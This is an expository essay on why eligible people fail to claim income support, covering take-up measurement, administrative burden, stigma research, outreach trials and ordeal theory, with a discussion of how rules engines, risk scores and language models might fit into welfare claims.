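# Administrative burden and benefit take-up when AI systems decide who gets income support

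## How income support is claimed and where people drop out

Income support is money that a government pays to people whose earnings are too low or have stopped. In most countries, people have to find out about the payment, apply for it and show that they qualify, and many who qualify never get it. Researchers call the share of qualifying people who get the money take-up, and they call what claiming demands of a person administrative burden. Both are old subjects in social policy, but whether the money reaches the people entitled to it becomes a more pressing question if automation leaves many more people dependent on public payments, as proposals for displaced workers assume, while AI systems take over part of the work of deciding who gets them.

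*How reliable are social safety nets in situations of acute economic need* (2024), an OECD comparison of 14 mostly rich countries, describes three main forms of income support. Under social insurance, such as unemployment insurance, workers earn a right to benefits through contributions. Universal payments go to everyone in a group, such as families with children or retirees, whatever their income or past employment. Means-tested aid goes to households with limited resources and is usually the last resort. The proof claimants must provide differs greatly among the three. A birth record may be enough for a child benefit, but claimants of means-tested aid must document their income, often their savings, and who lives in their household, and must do so again whenever any of these change. Workers who stay unemployed for a long time tend to start on insurance and end up on means-tested aid.

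Much of the research concerns two American programmes that provide food assistance (SNAP) and health cover (Medicaid) rather than cash. Both require the same kinds of forms, documents and renewals as means-tested cash benefits.

### The stages of a claim

People drop out at every stage of claiming income support. A typical claimant first hears of a benefit and thinks they might qualify. They then apply and prove their identity and income. If the benefit has conditions, such as looking for work, they show that they have met them. The agency decides the claim, then checks eligibility again every six or twelve months, a step called renewal, recertification or redetermination. A person it has wrongly refused or cut off can appeal.

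Each stage receives only those who got through the stage before, so take-up among potential new claimants is a product of conditional rates:

take-up = (share aware) × (share of those who apply) × (share of those who finish) × (share of those approved)

Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of entitled people know of a benefit, 80% of those apply, 80% of those finish the application, and the agency approves 95% of the finished claims. Then 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52, so about half of the entitled people get nothing, even though no stage loses more than 20% of the people who reach it. Out of every 100 entitled people, 15 never hear of the benefit, 17 hear of it but do not apply, about 14 start an application but do not finish, and about 3 finish and are wrongly refused. A flawless decision system would help only those 3, raising take-up to 54%. Raising the completion rate from 80% to 95%,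 with the approval rate unchanged, would raise take-up to 61%. Accuracy figures for automated decisions cover only claims that reach a decision, so they exclude everyone who dropped out earlier.

Renewal then reduces the number further. If nine in ten recipients who are still eligible get through each yearly check, the 52 become 47 after one year and 42 after two, unless some of those who lost benefits reapply. Moynihan, in *Administrative burden as a mechanism*, points out that this "churn" removes people who had already got through the process once.

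The rates at different stages affect one another, although the calculation assumes they are independent. Someone who expects a refusal is less likely to apply. A publicity campaign may also attract people who have less time and fewer documents than earlier applicants, and who are therefore less likely to finish. Frey and Hyee's 2024 evidence review for the OECD found that the people least connected to state institutions are the least likely to take up a benefit, even after a prompt. Improving one stage will therefore often raise take-up by less than the calculation predicts.

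### Measuring take-up

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025), from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry responsible for benefits, describes two ways the department calculates it. Caseload take-up compares the number of recipients with the number there would be if everyone claimed for the full period of their entitlement. Expenditure take-up makes the same comparison for the amount of money paid. The two can differ considerably because people with small entitlements claim less often. In a separate study of Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up for pensioners, the 32% of non-claiming households that were missing out on at least £50 a week accounted for about 72% of the unclaimed money.

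Coverage, which public debate often confuses with take-up, is the share of a broad population in need, such as everyone below the poverty line, that receives a benefit. Frey and Hyee report that in 2020, 21 of every 100 American families in poverty received TANF, the main cash programme for poor families with children. Most of the other 79 may not have qualified, in which case better forms would not help them. The OECD's 14-country comparison covers single-person households that were out of work and in the poorest tenth. More than four in five of them reported receiving a minimum-income benefit in Australia, France and the United Kingdom, compared with one in three in Italy. Either strict eligibility rules or low take-up can produce a figure like Italy's.

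Take-up is hard to measure mainly because no agency keeps a list of everyone who is entitled. Researchers usually estimate entitlement by applying a computer model of the benefit rules (a microsimulation) to households in a survey, then compare the result with the benefits those households report receiving. More recently, some have used linked administrative records, such as tax and benefit files, instead of surveys. Surveys often have poor data on savings, and respondents do not always report the benefits they get. Neither source contains much information on whether a person has met a job-search condition. For Germany's working-age minimum income, one study estimated non-take-up at 56% in 2014; a later one, which linked survey answers to administrative data, estimated it at 35 to 37%.

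Estimates of take-up also depend on which records are used. DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* (2025) used files covering almost every pensioner household in Great Britain, so it could estimate receipt for single districts, such as 83% in Tower Hamlets in east London and 44% in the rural Cotswolds. But the files hold no savings data, so the method counts some well-off households as eligible and understates receipt in affluent areas. The files also lack housing costs, which tends to overstate it. The analysis counts anyone entitled at any point in the year, whereas the official survey-based series counts people entitled on the day of the interview. DWP tells readers not to derive a national take-up rate from the analysis.

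The table gives recent estimates for seven programmes, subject to those cautions. The SNAP rate comes from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs the programme. The Pension Credit rate is DWP's official estimate, as reported in Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). The rest come from Frey and Hyee's review, which gives some of them as non-take-up rates.

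| Programme | Kind of benefit | Period or publication | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit, United Kingdom | Nearly universal cash | 2016–17 | 93% |
| SNAP, United States | Means-tested food assistance | Fiscal 2022 | 88% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, United States | Tax credit for low earners | 2011–17 | about 80% |
| Revenu de solidarité active, France | Means-tested cash | Published 2022 | about 66% in a given quarter |
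| Arbeitslosengeld II, Germany | Means-tested cash | Published 2020 | 63–65% |
| Pension Credit, Great Britain | Means-tested cash | 2023/24 | 62% |
| Working-age social assistance, Belgium | Means-tested cash | Published 2022 | 49–63% |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little because the methods differ. The broad order is more believable, with take-up highest for the nearly universal payment and lowest for means-tested cash. French households that miss out lose €330 a month on average. Age UK's *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty* puts the average loss for Pension Credit at £2,600 a year, not counting the help with council tax and energy bills that the benefit unlocks. Low take-up is a long-standing problem. An earlier OECD review, *Take-Up of Welfare Benefits in OECD Countries* (2004), found rates of 40 to 80% for social assistance and housing programmes, and the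 French rate has barely moved in a decade.

The Pension Credit figure is also a year out of date. A minister's written answer of 30 November, *Pensioners* (UK Parliament, 2026), referred MPs to a newer edition of the statistics, for the year ending 2025.

In Britain, DWP publishes no take-up rate for Universal Credit, the means-tested benefit for people of working age, who are the group most relevant to automation. It says a measure is still in development. *Unclaimed support* (2026), a University of Essex working paper, fills part of this gap with survey data and a microsimulation for 2008 to 2023. It finds that take-up of working-age means-tested support was considerably lower than that of Child Benefit and declined gradually as Universal Credit replaced the older benefits, apart from a temporary rise during the pandemic.

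Headcounts of claimants also leave out underpayment. According to Workplace Journal's *One in 10 pension credit claimants miss out on entitlement* (2025), about one in ten Pension Credit claimants received less than their full entitlement in the year ending 2025, with an average shortfall of about £700 each, but all of them count as having taken up the benefit.

### Three kinds of cost, two kinds of error

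The standard account of why people drop out, set out in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023), divides administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Before the American welfare reform of 1996, families on cash aid were automatically eligible for food stamps, as SNAP was then called. Afterwards they had to know that food stamps were a separate programme with its own application, and many did not realise they still qualified.

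Compliance costs are the time, money and documents that the process requires. In 2018 Tennessee posted families a 47-page form to renew their children's Medicaid health cover. Of 319,000 forms, more than 200,000 never came back and about 20,000 more were late or incomplete. The state dropped roughly a tenth of the children enrolled.

Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. Herd and Moynihan quote a caseworker in Maine describing clients who "choose poverty" over going back to beg for cash assistance.

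Stopping someone's benefits over a missing form, as in Tennessee, is a procedural denial, meaning that the agency has not found the person ineligible. Some of those children's families probably did earn too much by then. For those who still qualified, the stop was an exclusion error, which occurs when an agency refuses, cuts off or never reaches an eligible person. An inclusion error is a payment to someone who does not qualify. Take-up reflects only exclusion errors, so an agency could raise it close to 100% by paying everyone who asked, but it would then make a great many inclusion errors.

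Agencies can detect wrong payments more easily than abandoned claims, because a wrong payment leaves an entry in the accounts that an auditor can find, while a person who gives up on page 30 of an application leaves almost no record. The federal funding formula for American food assistance long reflected this imbalance by penalising states for overpayments but not for failing to enrol eligible people.

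### Three technologies under one name

Discussions of "AI in welfare" run together three kinds of software that do different jobs.

A rules engine applies written eligibility rules to the data entered and does not learn from examples. One rule might be to pay a set amount to a household of three if it earns less than a given threshold. Adams's *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage*, another chapter of the OECD's 2024 report, gives the traditional example of a system that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Such software can decide a whole claim, both eligibility and amount, as long as the facts are right and the programmers have read the law correctly. If they have misread it, every claim affected by the mistake will be wrong in the same way.

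A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, based on past cases, of the probability that a case contains fraud or error. It cannot establish that a particular person is ineligible. Officials can use it to choose which files to check first. If the agency also uses the score to stop payments, the people affected go without money during the checks. A fraud score may reduce inclusion errors, but it does not directly raise take-up.

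A language model, which reads and writes text, can answer a claimant's question, pull a wage figure off a payslip or flag a mismatch between a form and a bank statement. It is poorly suited to deciding entitlement because it may give a different answer when the same question is worded differently. It is more promising for the earlier steps, where 46 of the 48 people in the illustrative claim above dropped out.

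One agency may use all three systems in sequence, with a language model reading the payslip, a rules engine computing the award and a risk score flagging the file for review. When a claimant gets the wrong answer, how to fix it depends on which system failed.

Adams used a 2023 questionnaire to governments and found that AI use in social protection was still limited, except for chatbots. Other statistical methods were more common in automated decisions. Ambitions have grown since then. In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, Webb describes how the British government's AI Studio uses Herd and Moynihan's costs as prompts for designing AI agents, and asks whether agents could take on the learning, compliance and even psychological costs for people. He calls this a long-term "Moon-shot", which seems fair because the idea has no results so far.

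### Thirty years of American burdens

Means-tested benefits can become easier to claim, and computers can help, as Herd and Moynihan's history of American programmes shows. SNAP take-up fell from 75% in 1995 to 54% in 2001, after welfare reform cut the link with cash aid. Administrations of both parties then began removing obstacles. States lengthened the time between renewals, and most stopped asking for reports of income changes that did not affect eligibility. By 2009, 34 states no longer required an in-person interview at renewal, and by 2022, 49 offered online applications. Take-up rose to 69% in 2007, 82% in 2019 and 88% in 2022.

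Medicaid also became easier to claim and renew after the 2010 health reform, which limited renewals to one a year and required states to use data they already held before sending out paperwork. By 2016, 37 states were deciding at least some applications in real time. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which workers claim on their ordinary tax return without going through a welfare office, grew from about $11 billion in 1989 to $62 billion in 2017.

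Take-up is an imperfect measure of burden because it also rises when benefits are worth more, and pandemic-era expansions had raised SNAP spending shortly before the record year. But take-up had been climbing since 2001, and it rose more in states that introduced electronic applications earlier. Evidently, software can lower burdens when the rules behind it also become less burdensome.

Some people gained much more than others. Herd and Moynihan cite SNAP take-up figures ranging from 70% in California, where counties administer the programme, to 99% in Washington State. Roughly two-thirds of those who miss out on the tax credit earn too little to have to file a return, so the simple route through the tax system doesn't reach them. TANF, which states run with wide discretion, reaches only about 40% of those eligible, and five states refused nearly 90% of applicants. In his summary of the paper,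 Moynihan says that the most economically vulnerable Americans are concentrated in shrinking programmes with growing burdens.

The tax credit is the least burdensome of these programmes, but a person with no earnings for the year cannot claim it. A worker whose job disappears could easily end up having to claim from a more burdensome programme.

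## Information, paperwork and stigma: why eligible people do not claim

In the illustrative claim above, 17 of every 100 entitled people had heard of the benefit but did not apply, and another 14 started an application and gave up. Economists usually treat this as a choice. A person claims if the money they expect is worth more to them than the trouble of getting it:

p × b × T > L + C + S

On the left, b is the monthly payment, T is the number of months the person expects to receive it, and p is their estimate of the chance of approval. The right side contains learning costs, compliance costs and stigma, all in money terms. The economist Robert Moffitt added stigma to a formal model of this kind in 1983. In his model, someone could sensibly turn money down if being on welfare felt bad enough to outweigh the payment.

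For many people, though, the payment looks worth far more than the time and money it takes to apply. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP food assistance. New recipients got about $1,300 a year, and roughly three in four applications succeeded, so an application was worth about $975 over the first year. Surveys from the late 1990s found that applying took about five hours and $10 in expenses, and the process has become somewhat easier since, so the return is more than $190 an hour. Even someone due only $16 a month would make about $27 an hour. Yet in 2012 only 42% of eligible older Americans received SNAP. Either many people would give up hundreds of dollars to avoid the shame of claiming, or they are not doing this calculation, or they are doing it with very different numbers.

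Currie (2004) reviewed the American and British research in *The Take Up of Social Benefits* and judged that the concrete costs of applying, such as paperwork, probably matter a good deal more than stigma. She doubted, however, that anyone could devise a definitive test of stigma. Low take-up also affected many social insurance programmes that have no means test. She noted that removing a single barrier often has little effect, as the inequality predicts. Someone who faces $1,500 in costs to get an expected $1,000 will still not apply if simpler paperwork saves them $300. A later review, Ko and Moffitt's *Takeup of Social Benefits*, covered estimates from around the world and found some general patterns in take-up rates but no easy explanation for them.

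### Misjudged eligibility and scarce attention

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo keep the comparison of gains and costs but allow people to be wrong about the gains. Leaving aside changes in working hours, a person with income y in their model applies when

u(y + (1 + ε)B) − u(y) > k + c

B is the true benefit and u converts money into well-being. ε is the error in the person's belief about the benefit, so someone with ε = −0.5 expects half of what they would get, and someone with ε = −1 expects nothing. The burden of applying, including stigma, is k + c, where k is the part an agency can change and c varies from person to person. An agency can reduce the error ε by sending a letter about eligibility, and can lower k by providing a helper who fills in the form.

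Surveys cited by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo suggest that about half of the people who probably qualify for SNAP but do not get it are unaware that they qualify. If someone thinks the chance of approval is one in ten when it is really three in four, they will value an application at $130 when its expected value is $975. A little embarrassment is then enough to stop them from applying.

Other problems are harder to fit into the model because the person never makes the comparison. They may leave the letter unopened, or mean to deal with it next week. The behavioural researchers Mullainathan and Shafir argue that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax", meaning that people dealing with rent, shifts and overdue bills have less attention left for clearly worthwhile tasks, such as claiming a benefit. If this is right, some changes that should not affect a careful calculator will have a large effect.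 Sending the same letter again or giving it a cleaner layout should raise claims, while stating a bigger sum might matter less than expected.

### What letters and helpers achieved

Researchers have tested these ideas in large randomised trials. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, to vary the notices sent to 35,050 Californians who had filed a tax return and appeared to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) but had not claimed it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's trial covered 31,888 people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid but not SNAP. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, ran six trials on the same tax credit and its Californian supplement, with about a million households, many of which did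 not file tax returns. The table gives the main results of all three studies. For Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, it uses the Californian trial limited to people with no recent tax return.

| Trial | What people got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and Manoli, tax credit | Dense notice, long worksheet | 14% claimed |
| | Simple notice, short worksheet | 23% claimed |
| | Simple notice stating a possible amount | 31% claimed |
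| Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, food assistance | Nothing | 6% enrolled within nine months |
| | Letter and reminder | 11% enrolled |
| | Letter, reminder and help by phone | 18% enrolled |
| Linos and colleagues, tax credit, non-filers | Nothing | about 2.4% claimed |
| | One of eight letters | no detectable change |

People in the IRS trial only had to sign a short worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope to receive an average of $511. All of them had ignored a similar notice a few months earlier. The densest mailing was nearly a copy of that notice, yet 14% of people responded to it, which is hard to explain if they had considered the first notice and decided not to claim. The original two-page notice lowered the response rate by 6 percentage points compared with a one-page redesign, and extra worksheet questions about conditions that every recipient already met lowered it by 4 points.

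When Bhargava and Manoli added more explanation, in a flyer with the full benefit schedule and a list of myths and realities, claims fell by almost 4 points. In a separate online survey, the flyer made the offer seem more complex and lowered the benefit people expected. Stating an amount helped, but larger amounts did not help more. Among people with children, a notice mentioning up to $3,043 raised the response by 13 points, while figures above $5,000 raised it by only 4 to 6. Bhargava and Manoli guess that people who see a very large sum conclude that they would have heard of it already, so it can't be meant for them. Every group in this trial got a mailing, so the trial is better evidence on which letter works than on how much a letter achieves compared with none.

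The Pennsylvania trial had a control group that got nothing, and it tested information separately from help with applying. Both treated groups got nearly identical letters from the state, with a reminder postcard eight weeks later for those who had not called. The only real difference was the phone number, which connected one group to the state's benefits department and the other to Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Benefits Data Trust staff filled in and submitted the application, advised on documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who applied.

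About 30% of people called in each group, so the offer of help did not lead more people to call. But 60% of callers who reached the non-profit applied, compared with 31% of those who reached the state. The helpers got more people to apply but had little visible effect on approval, since about the same share of applications succeeded in every group. The gap between the groups was still about 90% as large after 23 months, so the letters did more than speed up claims that people would have made anyway.

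Finkelstein and Notowidigdo put the cost at about $20 for each extra person enrolled by letter and $60 by letter and phone help. This comparison makes the letters look slightly better than they are, because they reach the easiest cases first. Adding phone help to the letters costs about $6 more per person contacted and enrols 7 more people in every 100, or roughly $85 per additional enrolment. That is still small compared with $1,300 a year in food assistance. Leaving out the 35-cent reminder cut enrolment from 11% to 9%. A harder problem is that 70% of people never called, although the post office returned fewer than 1% of the letters. The people who did respond were also less needy, on average, than those who enrolled without prompting.

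### Why the Californian messages failed

Linos and colleagues found no comparable effect in California, even though the state and federal credits together could reach $5,500 for a single parent of two earning about $7,000. They tested text messages and letters, in formal and informal designs, from a charity, the state tax agency and county welfare offices. Some messages gave the average credit or a personal estimate. Others pointed people to help online, by text, by phone or at a nearby free tax-preparation site. No version measurably increased tax filing or claims. The three largest trials were precise enough to rule out a gain of even half a percentage point.

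In one trial, about 10% of people who got a text clicked the link. Messages with a personal estimate of the credit drew more clicks than a basic message (11.6% against 8.7%). Letters from the tax agency drew about three times as many website visits as letters from the charity. The wording meant to gain people's attention and trust apparently did so, but they still did not claim.

The most likely reason is that the Californians had more left to do. People in the IRS trial had already filed a return and only needed to sign a form. The older Pennsylvanians were already on Medicaid, and some of them reached a person who would do most of the paperwork during the call. Many of the Californians had to file a tax return, perhaps for the first time, and those who wanted free help had to find the site, go when it was open and bring the right documents. In the model's notation, the messages may have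 corrected ε but left k almost unchanged. An American trial on student aid, which Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite for comparison, fits this explanation. Information about eligibility alone had no detectable effect, but information combined with help completing a streamlined application raised college enrolment by 8 percentage points.

The trials also differed in whom they contacted. The IRS contacted people who appeared from its records to qualify. Four of the Californian trials used a commercial marketing list that had little information about earnings, and the people on it were 60 on average. A person without earnings cannot get the credit, so some messages must have gone to people with nothing to claim, which would make any effect on the rest look smaller than it was. This probably does not explain the whole result. The other two trials used food-assistance and wage records to pick out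 households that seemed eligible, for an average of $2,715, and the messages had no detectable effect there either. But those two trials were smaller and could rule out only gains above about 1 to 1.5 points, and in one of them 43% of households had filed that year's return before the messages went out.

Distrust may also have played a part. A text offering thousands of dollars looks a lot like a scam. Linos and colleagues also suggest, but could not test, that some immigrant families in 2018 and 2019 may have feared that the authorities would use their tax returns against them.

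The result matters because governments mostly use low-cost outreach. Linos and colleagues cite an estimate that letters, postcards and emails make up almost 90% of American government nudges (small changes in how officials present a choice), while prompting people in person accounts for less than 1%. Software that finds entitled people in the records and messages them is the same kind of outreach, better targeted. It should work where only a signature is missing, but it will probably achieve little where the person still has to fill in a long form. For the same reason, a chatbot that only explains the rules is more like the Californian texts than the Pennsylvanian helpers.

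### Shame, judgement and disrespect

Clearer letters and shorter forms do little to reduce stigma directly. Bhargava and Manoli tested two messages that were meant to. Presenting the credit as something people had earned through hours of work made no difference, and mentioning that four out of five people claim their refund lowered the response by 4 points. There may have been little shame for the messages to remove, since workers claim this credit on an ordinary tax form, and in the accompanying online survey fewer than 4% of people disagreed with the statement that they respect anyone who claims it. The trial therefore doesn't show that stigma is unimportant, and its results are less informative about cash welfare.

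Stigma also covers several different experiences. A claimant may feel ashamed in private, expect friends and neighbours to look down on them, or expect officials to treat them badly. They may feel one of these strongly and the others hardly at all. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) built a questionnaire that measures all three, as well as the respondent's own low opinion of people on benefits. They then asked each person in a national sample of 4,376 Americans about one programme and whether they would apply for it.

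Private shame was the most closely linked to willingness to apply. Among low-income respondents, those who scored one standard deviation higher on shame were about 19 points less likely to say they would apply. The difference was about 12 points for a low opinion of recipients, and smaller still, down to about 9 points, for the judgement people expected from others and the treatment they expected from officials.

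These are large differences, but they describe what people say they would do. Across programmes, the answers matched actual take-up only loosely. TANF, for which 59% said they would apply, was a notable exception and did not fit even this loose pattern. People already on benefits reported less shame and were much more willing to apply (85%, against 61% of others), but the survey does not establish whether shame affects claiming or the reverse. People who feel little shame may be more likely to claim, claiming may reduce shame, or people who have decided not to claim may find reasons afterwards.

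The survey is more useful for comparing programmes. All the means-tested programmes carried more stigma than Social Security (the public pension). Among them, TANF and rental assistance carried the most and Medicaid the least. The gap in private shame between TANF and Medicaid was larger than the gap between conservatives and liberals. Evidence from health cover may therefore understate how much stigma deters people from claiming cash benefits.

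A programme's rules also affect its stigma. In another experiment, Lasky-Fink and colleagues showed 4,000 people pairs of imaginary programmes with randomly varied features and asked which carried more stigma. Participants judged programmes limited to families of three with incomes below $10,000 to be more stigmatising than programmes open to incomes up to $58,000, by 4 to 5 points on each measure. They also judged unrestricted cash to be slightly more shameful than help in kind.

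Stigma can also affect claimants indirectly, by adding to the paperwork. In the main survey, people with a lower opinion of recipients were considerably more willing to accept work requirements and demands for documents. If voters and politicians act on such opinions, S in the formula increases L and C, and counting only the people who are too ashamed to claim will underestimate the harm stigma does.

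### What recipients hide

Researchers used to measure stigma from behaviour with Moffitt's approach, estimating how many eligible people should claim and attributing the unexplained shortfall to stigma. But the shortfall may equally come from confusion, difficult forms or errors in the data. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2025) instead examines which benefit recipients conceal that they receive benefits.

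They linked two national surveys to records of every SNAP and cash-assistance payment in New York State from 2007 to 2012. In the larger survey, 25% of the households that received SNAP did not report it, and for cash assistance the figure was 59%. Forgetting accounts for some of this. To isolate stigma, Celhay and colleagues reasoned that receiving benefits is less embarrassing where many neighbours do the same, so recipients should hide it less in those areas. They estimated

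Pr(recipient does not report) = Φ(α + δP + Xβ)

where P is the share of households in the neighbourhood that receive the benefit, X stands for income and other characteristics, and Φ turns the total into a probability. A negative δ is the sign of stigma, and that is what they found. Where local receipt was 10 points higher, concealment was 0.9 points lower for SNAP and 3.2 points lower for cash. The corresponding figures in the other survey, which relies entirely on interviewers, were 1.5 and 7.2 points.

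Neighbourhoods differ in many other ways, so Celhay and colleagues checked several alternative explanations. The SNAP result held when they used only the differences in local receipt that come from distance to a welfare office. They also checked whether people in low-receipt areas are less cooperative with surveys, and found that these people were no more likely to refuse a question about their earnings. The equivalent estimates for cash assistance were too imprecise to add much.

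This is good evidence that welfare stigma is real and depends on who else is claiming. It cannot show how many people stigma keeps from claiming, because everyone in the sample had claimed, and the people most ashamed of benefits may never have entered it. The effect is also small compared with the overall amount of concealment. Still, hiding a benefit affects take-up in a way the simple formula leaves out. People who keep quiet about a payment do not tell their neighbours that it exists or how to get it, so stigma can raise learning costs even for people who would feel no shame themselves.

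### Replacing the official with software

If part of the shame comes from having to explain oneself to another person, a machine might reduce it. The best support for this idea in these studies comes from the New York data, where some households answered the survey by post and others spoke to an interviewer. SNAP recipients who spoke to an interviewer concealed their benefits more where few neighbours claimed, but this pattern disappeared among those who answered by post. Celhay and colleagues also cite a long line of survey research suggesting that people more readily disclose embarrassing facts when no interviewer is present.

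An online claim may work in the same way, but the comparison is limited evidence for this. Interviewers contacted only the households that had not returned the form, so the two groups already differed. Answers on a benefit claim also affect the claimant's income, which survey answers do not. A language model, unlike a paper form, can ask follow-up questions in ordinary sentences. Claimants might find this more like a form or more like an interview, and the New York data do not show which.

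Software that removed all the discomfort of dealing with officials would still leave private shame, the part of stigma most closely tied to willingness to apply. In separate analyses by Lasky-Fink and colleagues, private shame accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in willingness that their model could explain, and expected treatment by officials for less than a third. The two overlap, so these shares cannot be added together. The IRS trial results suggest the same. Nobody in the trial had to face an official or be seen in a welfare office, yet 69% of the people who got the most successful notice did not claim.

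Officials and helpers can also make claiming easier to bear. Linos and colleagues cite interviews in which tax-credit recipients complained of long queues and rude treatment at free tax-help sites, but felt that commercial tax preparers treated them "like a valued customer". The staff at both were human but behaved differently, so a fair test of software would compare it with good helpers as well as bad ones. In Pennsylvania, the non-profit assigned callers to staff by rotation, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found no sign that some employees got better results than others. The procedure may therefore have mattered more than the employee's personality. That is encouraging for automation, because software can copy a procedure, although everyone who called the non-profit spoke to a person.

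Automation could also add to stigma by making claimants feel like suspects. The studies here offer only indirect evidence, because the results below concern the fear of being checked, not the experience of being checked by a machine. In Bhargava and Manoli's online survey, people put the chance of an audit after claiming the tax credit at 23%, when the true rate was about 2%. In their trial, a promise that nobody would face a penalty for an honest mistake did not raise claims. A system advertised as able to cross-check records might well put off people who already overestimate how closely the government is watching them. An automated demand for proof could feel less personal than a caseworker's doubt, or it could feel worse because claimants have nobody to explain themselves to.

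Removing paperwork may not reduce shame for everyone. In the experiment with imaginary programmes, liberals were 3.2 points more likely to say they would be ashamed to use a programme with heavy requirements than one with light requirements, while conservatives were 3.7 points less likely. Having to work for a benefit seems to make it feel more deserved for some people, and a payment that takes little effort to claim might feel more like charity. The differences are small, and participants were not making real claims.

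Designers face a similar trade-off over control. One of Webb's design prompts is an agent that eases the loss of autonomy people feel when they deal with the state. An agent that handles the whole claim could spare someone a humiliating conversation but leave them with less say over what the government learns about them.

None of these studies compared take-up with and without an official. The Pennsylvania trial could do so by adding one more group. Everyone would get the same letter, but some callers would reach a member of staff and others software offering the same help. Enrolment nine months later would show whether the change affected claims, and Lasky-Fink and colleagues' questionnaire could show which kind of stigma, if any, had changed.

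## Whether burdens screen out the right people

People who give up on a claim differ systematically from others entitled to the benefit. If most of them were the people who needed the money least, the paperwork would help direct it to those in greater need, and some economists have defended paperwork on those grounds. They call such a burden an ordeal, meaning a requirement that produces nothing in itself but that only people in real need will think worth meeting.

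### The argument for ordeals

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argue that if officials could observe how badly each person needed help, they could pay the needy without making anyone queue. In practice, officials see only rough signs of need, such as reported earnings, and a fairly comfortable person can look poor on paper by working less or hiding income. Budgets are limited, so money paid to that person is not available for anyone else. A tedious procedure can then help by discouraging better-off people from applying, provided that the hassle outweighs the benefit for them but not for the needy.

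Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to a needy person and 60 to a less needy one. Queueing imposes a burden of 40 on the needy person and 80 on the less needy one, who gives up better-paid work to wait. The needy person gains 60 by claiming, while the less needy person would lose 20 and so doesn't claim. A burden that is the same for everyone can also screen people out if the benefit's value to them differs enough. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's own example, the benefit is worth 100 to one person and 10 to another, so only the first claims when the burden is 11 for both.

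The queue still leaves the needy person 40 worse off than they would be without it. They gain only if the agency passes on to them what it saves by not paying the other person, and if the larger payment is worth more than 140 to them. The theory assumes that the saving is passed on rather than kept by the treasury, which is easy to forget when a government introduces a burden to cut spending.

The argument also depends on the type of burden. If a form is so hard that its burden on the needy person is 120, they drop out. If the less needy person is good with forms and their burden is only 30, they claim, and the benefit goes to the wrong person. Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that any workable set of restrictions would let some impostors through and deny benefits to some intended recipients.

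Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, analysed an ordeal in which claimants must do public work, which they assumed to be worthless so that only its screening effect mattered. An hour of this work costs a person the wage they could have earned elsewhere. If officials cannot see anyone's earnings, the work test is certain to be cheaper than paying everybody when

w(poor) < (1 − s) × w(others)

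where w is the hourly wage and s is the share of the target group who are poor. If poor people can earn $8 an hour and the others $20, the test is cheaper when 40% of the group are poor, since 8 is less than 12. At 70% the right-hand side falls to 6 and the guarantee disappears. The test has a cost even when it works, because poor people earn less while they do the compulsory work and so need a larger payment to reach the poverty line.

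Besley and Coate found that work tests are less useful when the government can observe incomes. The tests also go wrong when some poor people cannot work and officials cannot easily identify them. Besley and Coate's examples are people with bad backs or certain mental ailments.

### Accuracy at the price of take-up

Much of the paperwork in a claim is there to check whether the person qualifies, and the burden is a side effect. Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, built a model of this. An agency wants to pay people whose earning ability a is below a limit ā, but it sees only an imperfect measure of a. More scrutiny (α), such as extra documents or interviews, makes the measure more accurate. It also costs the claimant more, an amount f(α). Some people's circumstances are harder to establish than others', which the model represents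 with a larger σ. A claimant who knows all this and does not mind risk applies when

P(α(ā − a)/σ) > f(α)/B

The left side is the chance of approval, and the right side is the burden as a share of the benefit B. The table applies the formula to three invented claimants, with a $1,000 benefit and normally distributed measurement errors. Doubling the scrutiny raises the burden from $350 to $700, so the minimum chance of approval that makes a claim worthwhile rises from 35% to 70%.

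| Claimant | Chance of approval, light scrutiny | Applies? | Chance of approval, heavy scrutiny | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, easy to document | 84% | Yes | 98% | Yes |
| Eligible, hard to document | 58% | Yes | 66% | No |
| Slightly over the limit | 40% | Yes | 31% | No |

Heavier scrutiny makes a wrongful refusal of the first claimant less likely and keeps the third from applying. But it also deters the second, who is just as poor as the first. Kleven and Kopczuk suggest that such claimants include people who face a language barrier or are unfamiliar with official procedures. They would have a better chance of approval under the stricter process if they applied, but applying is too burdensome to be worthwhile.

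Kleven and Kopczuk assume that the government wants to pay as many truly poor people as it can from a fixed budget. With a very small budget, it can spend all the money on poor people. With a large enough budget, it can pay everybody and drop the checks. With a budget between these, the best programme makes both inclusion and exclusion errors, and some eligible people never apply. In their main simulations, the burden used up between 35% and 65% of the benefit's value.

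On this account, low take-up may result from a deliberate trade-off and not just from bad design. That does not make it desirable, because the government in the model ignores the time and distress involved in claiming, and Kleven and Kopczuk present their work as an explanation of what governments do, not as advice. They also found that raising the benefit attracts a higher ratio of poor applicants to others than loosening eligibility rules or simplifying procedures does, although it costs more.

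### Evidence from Indonesia and the United States

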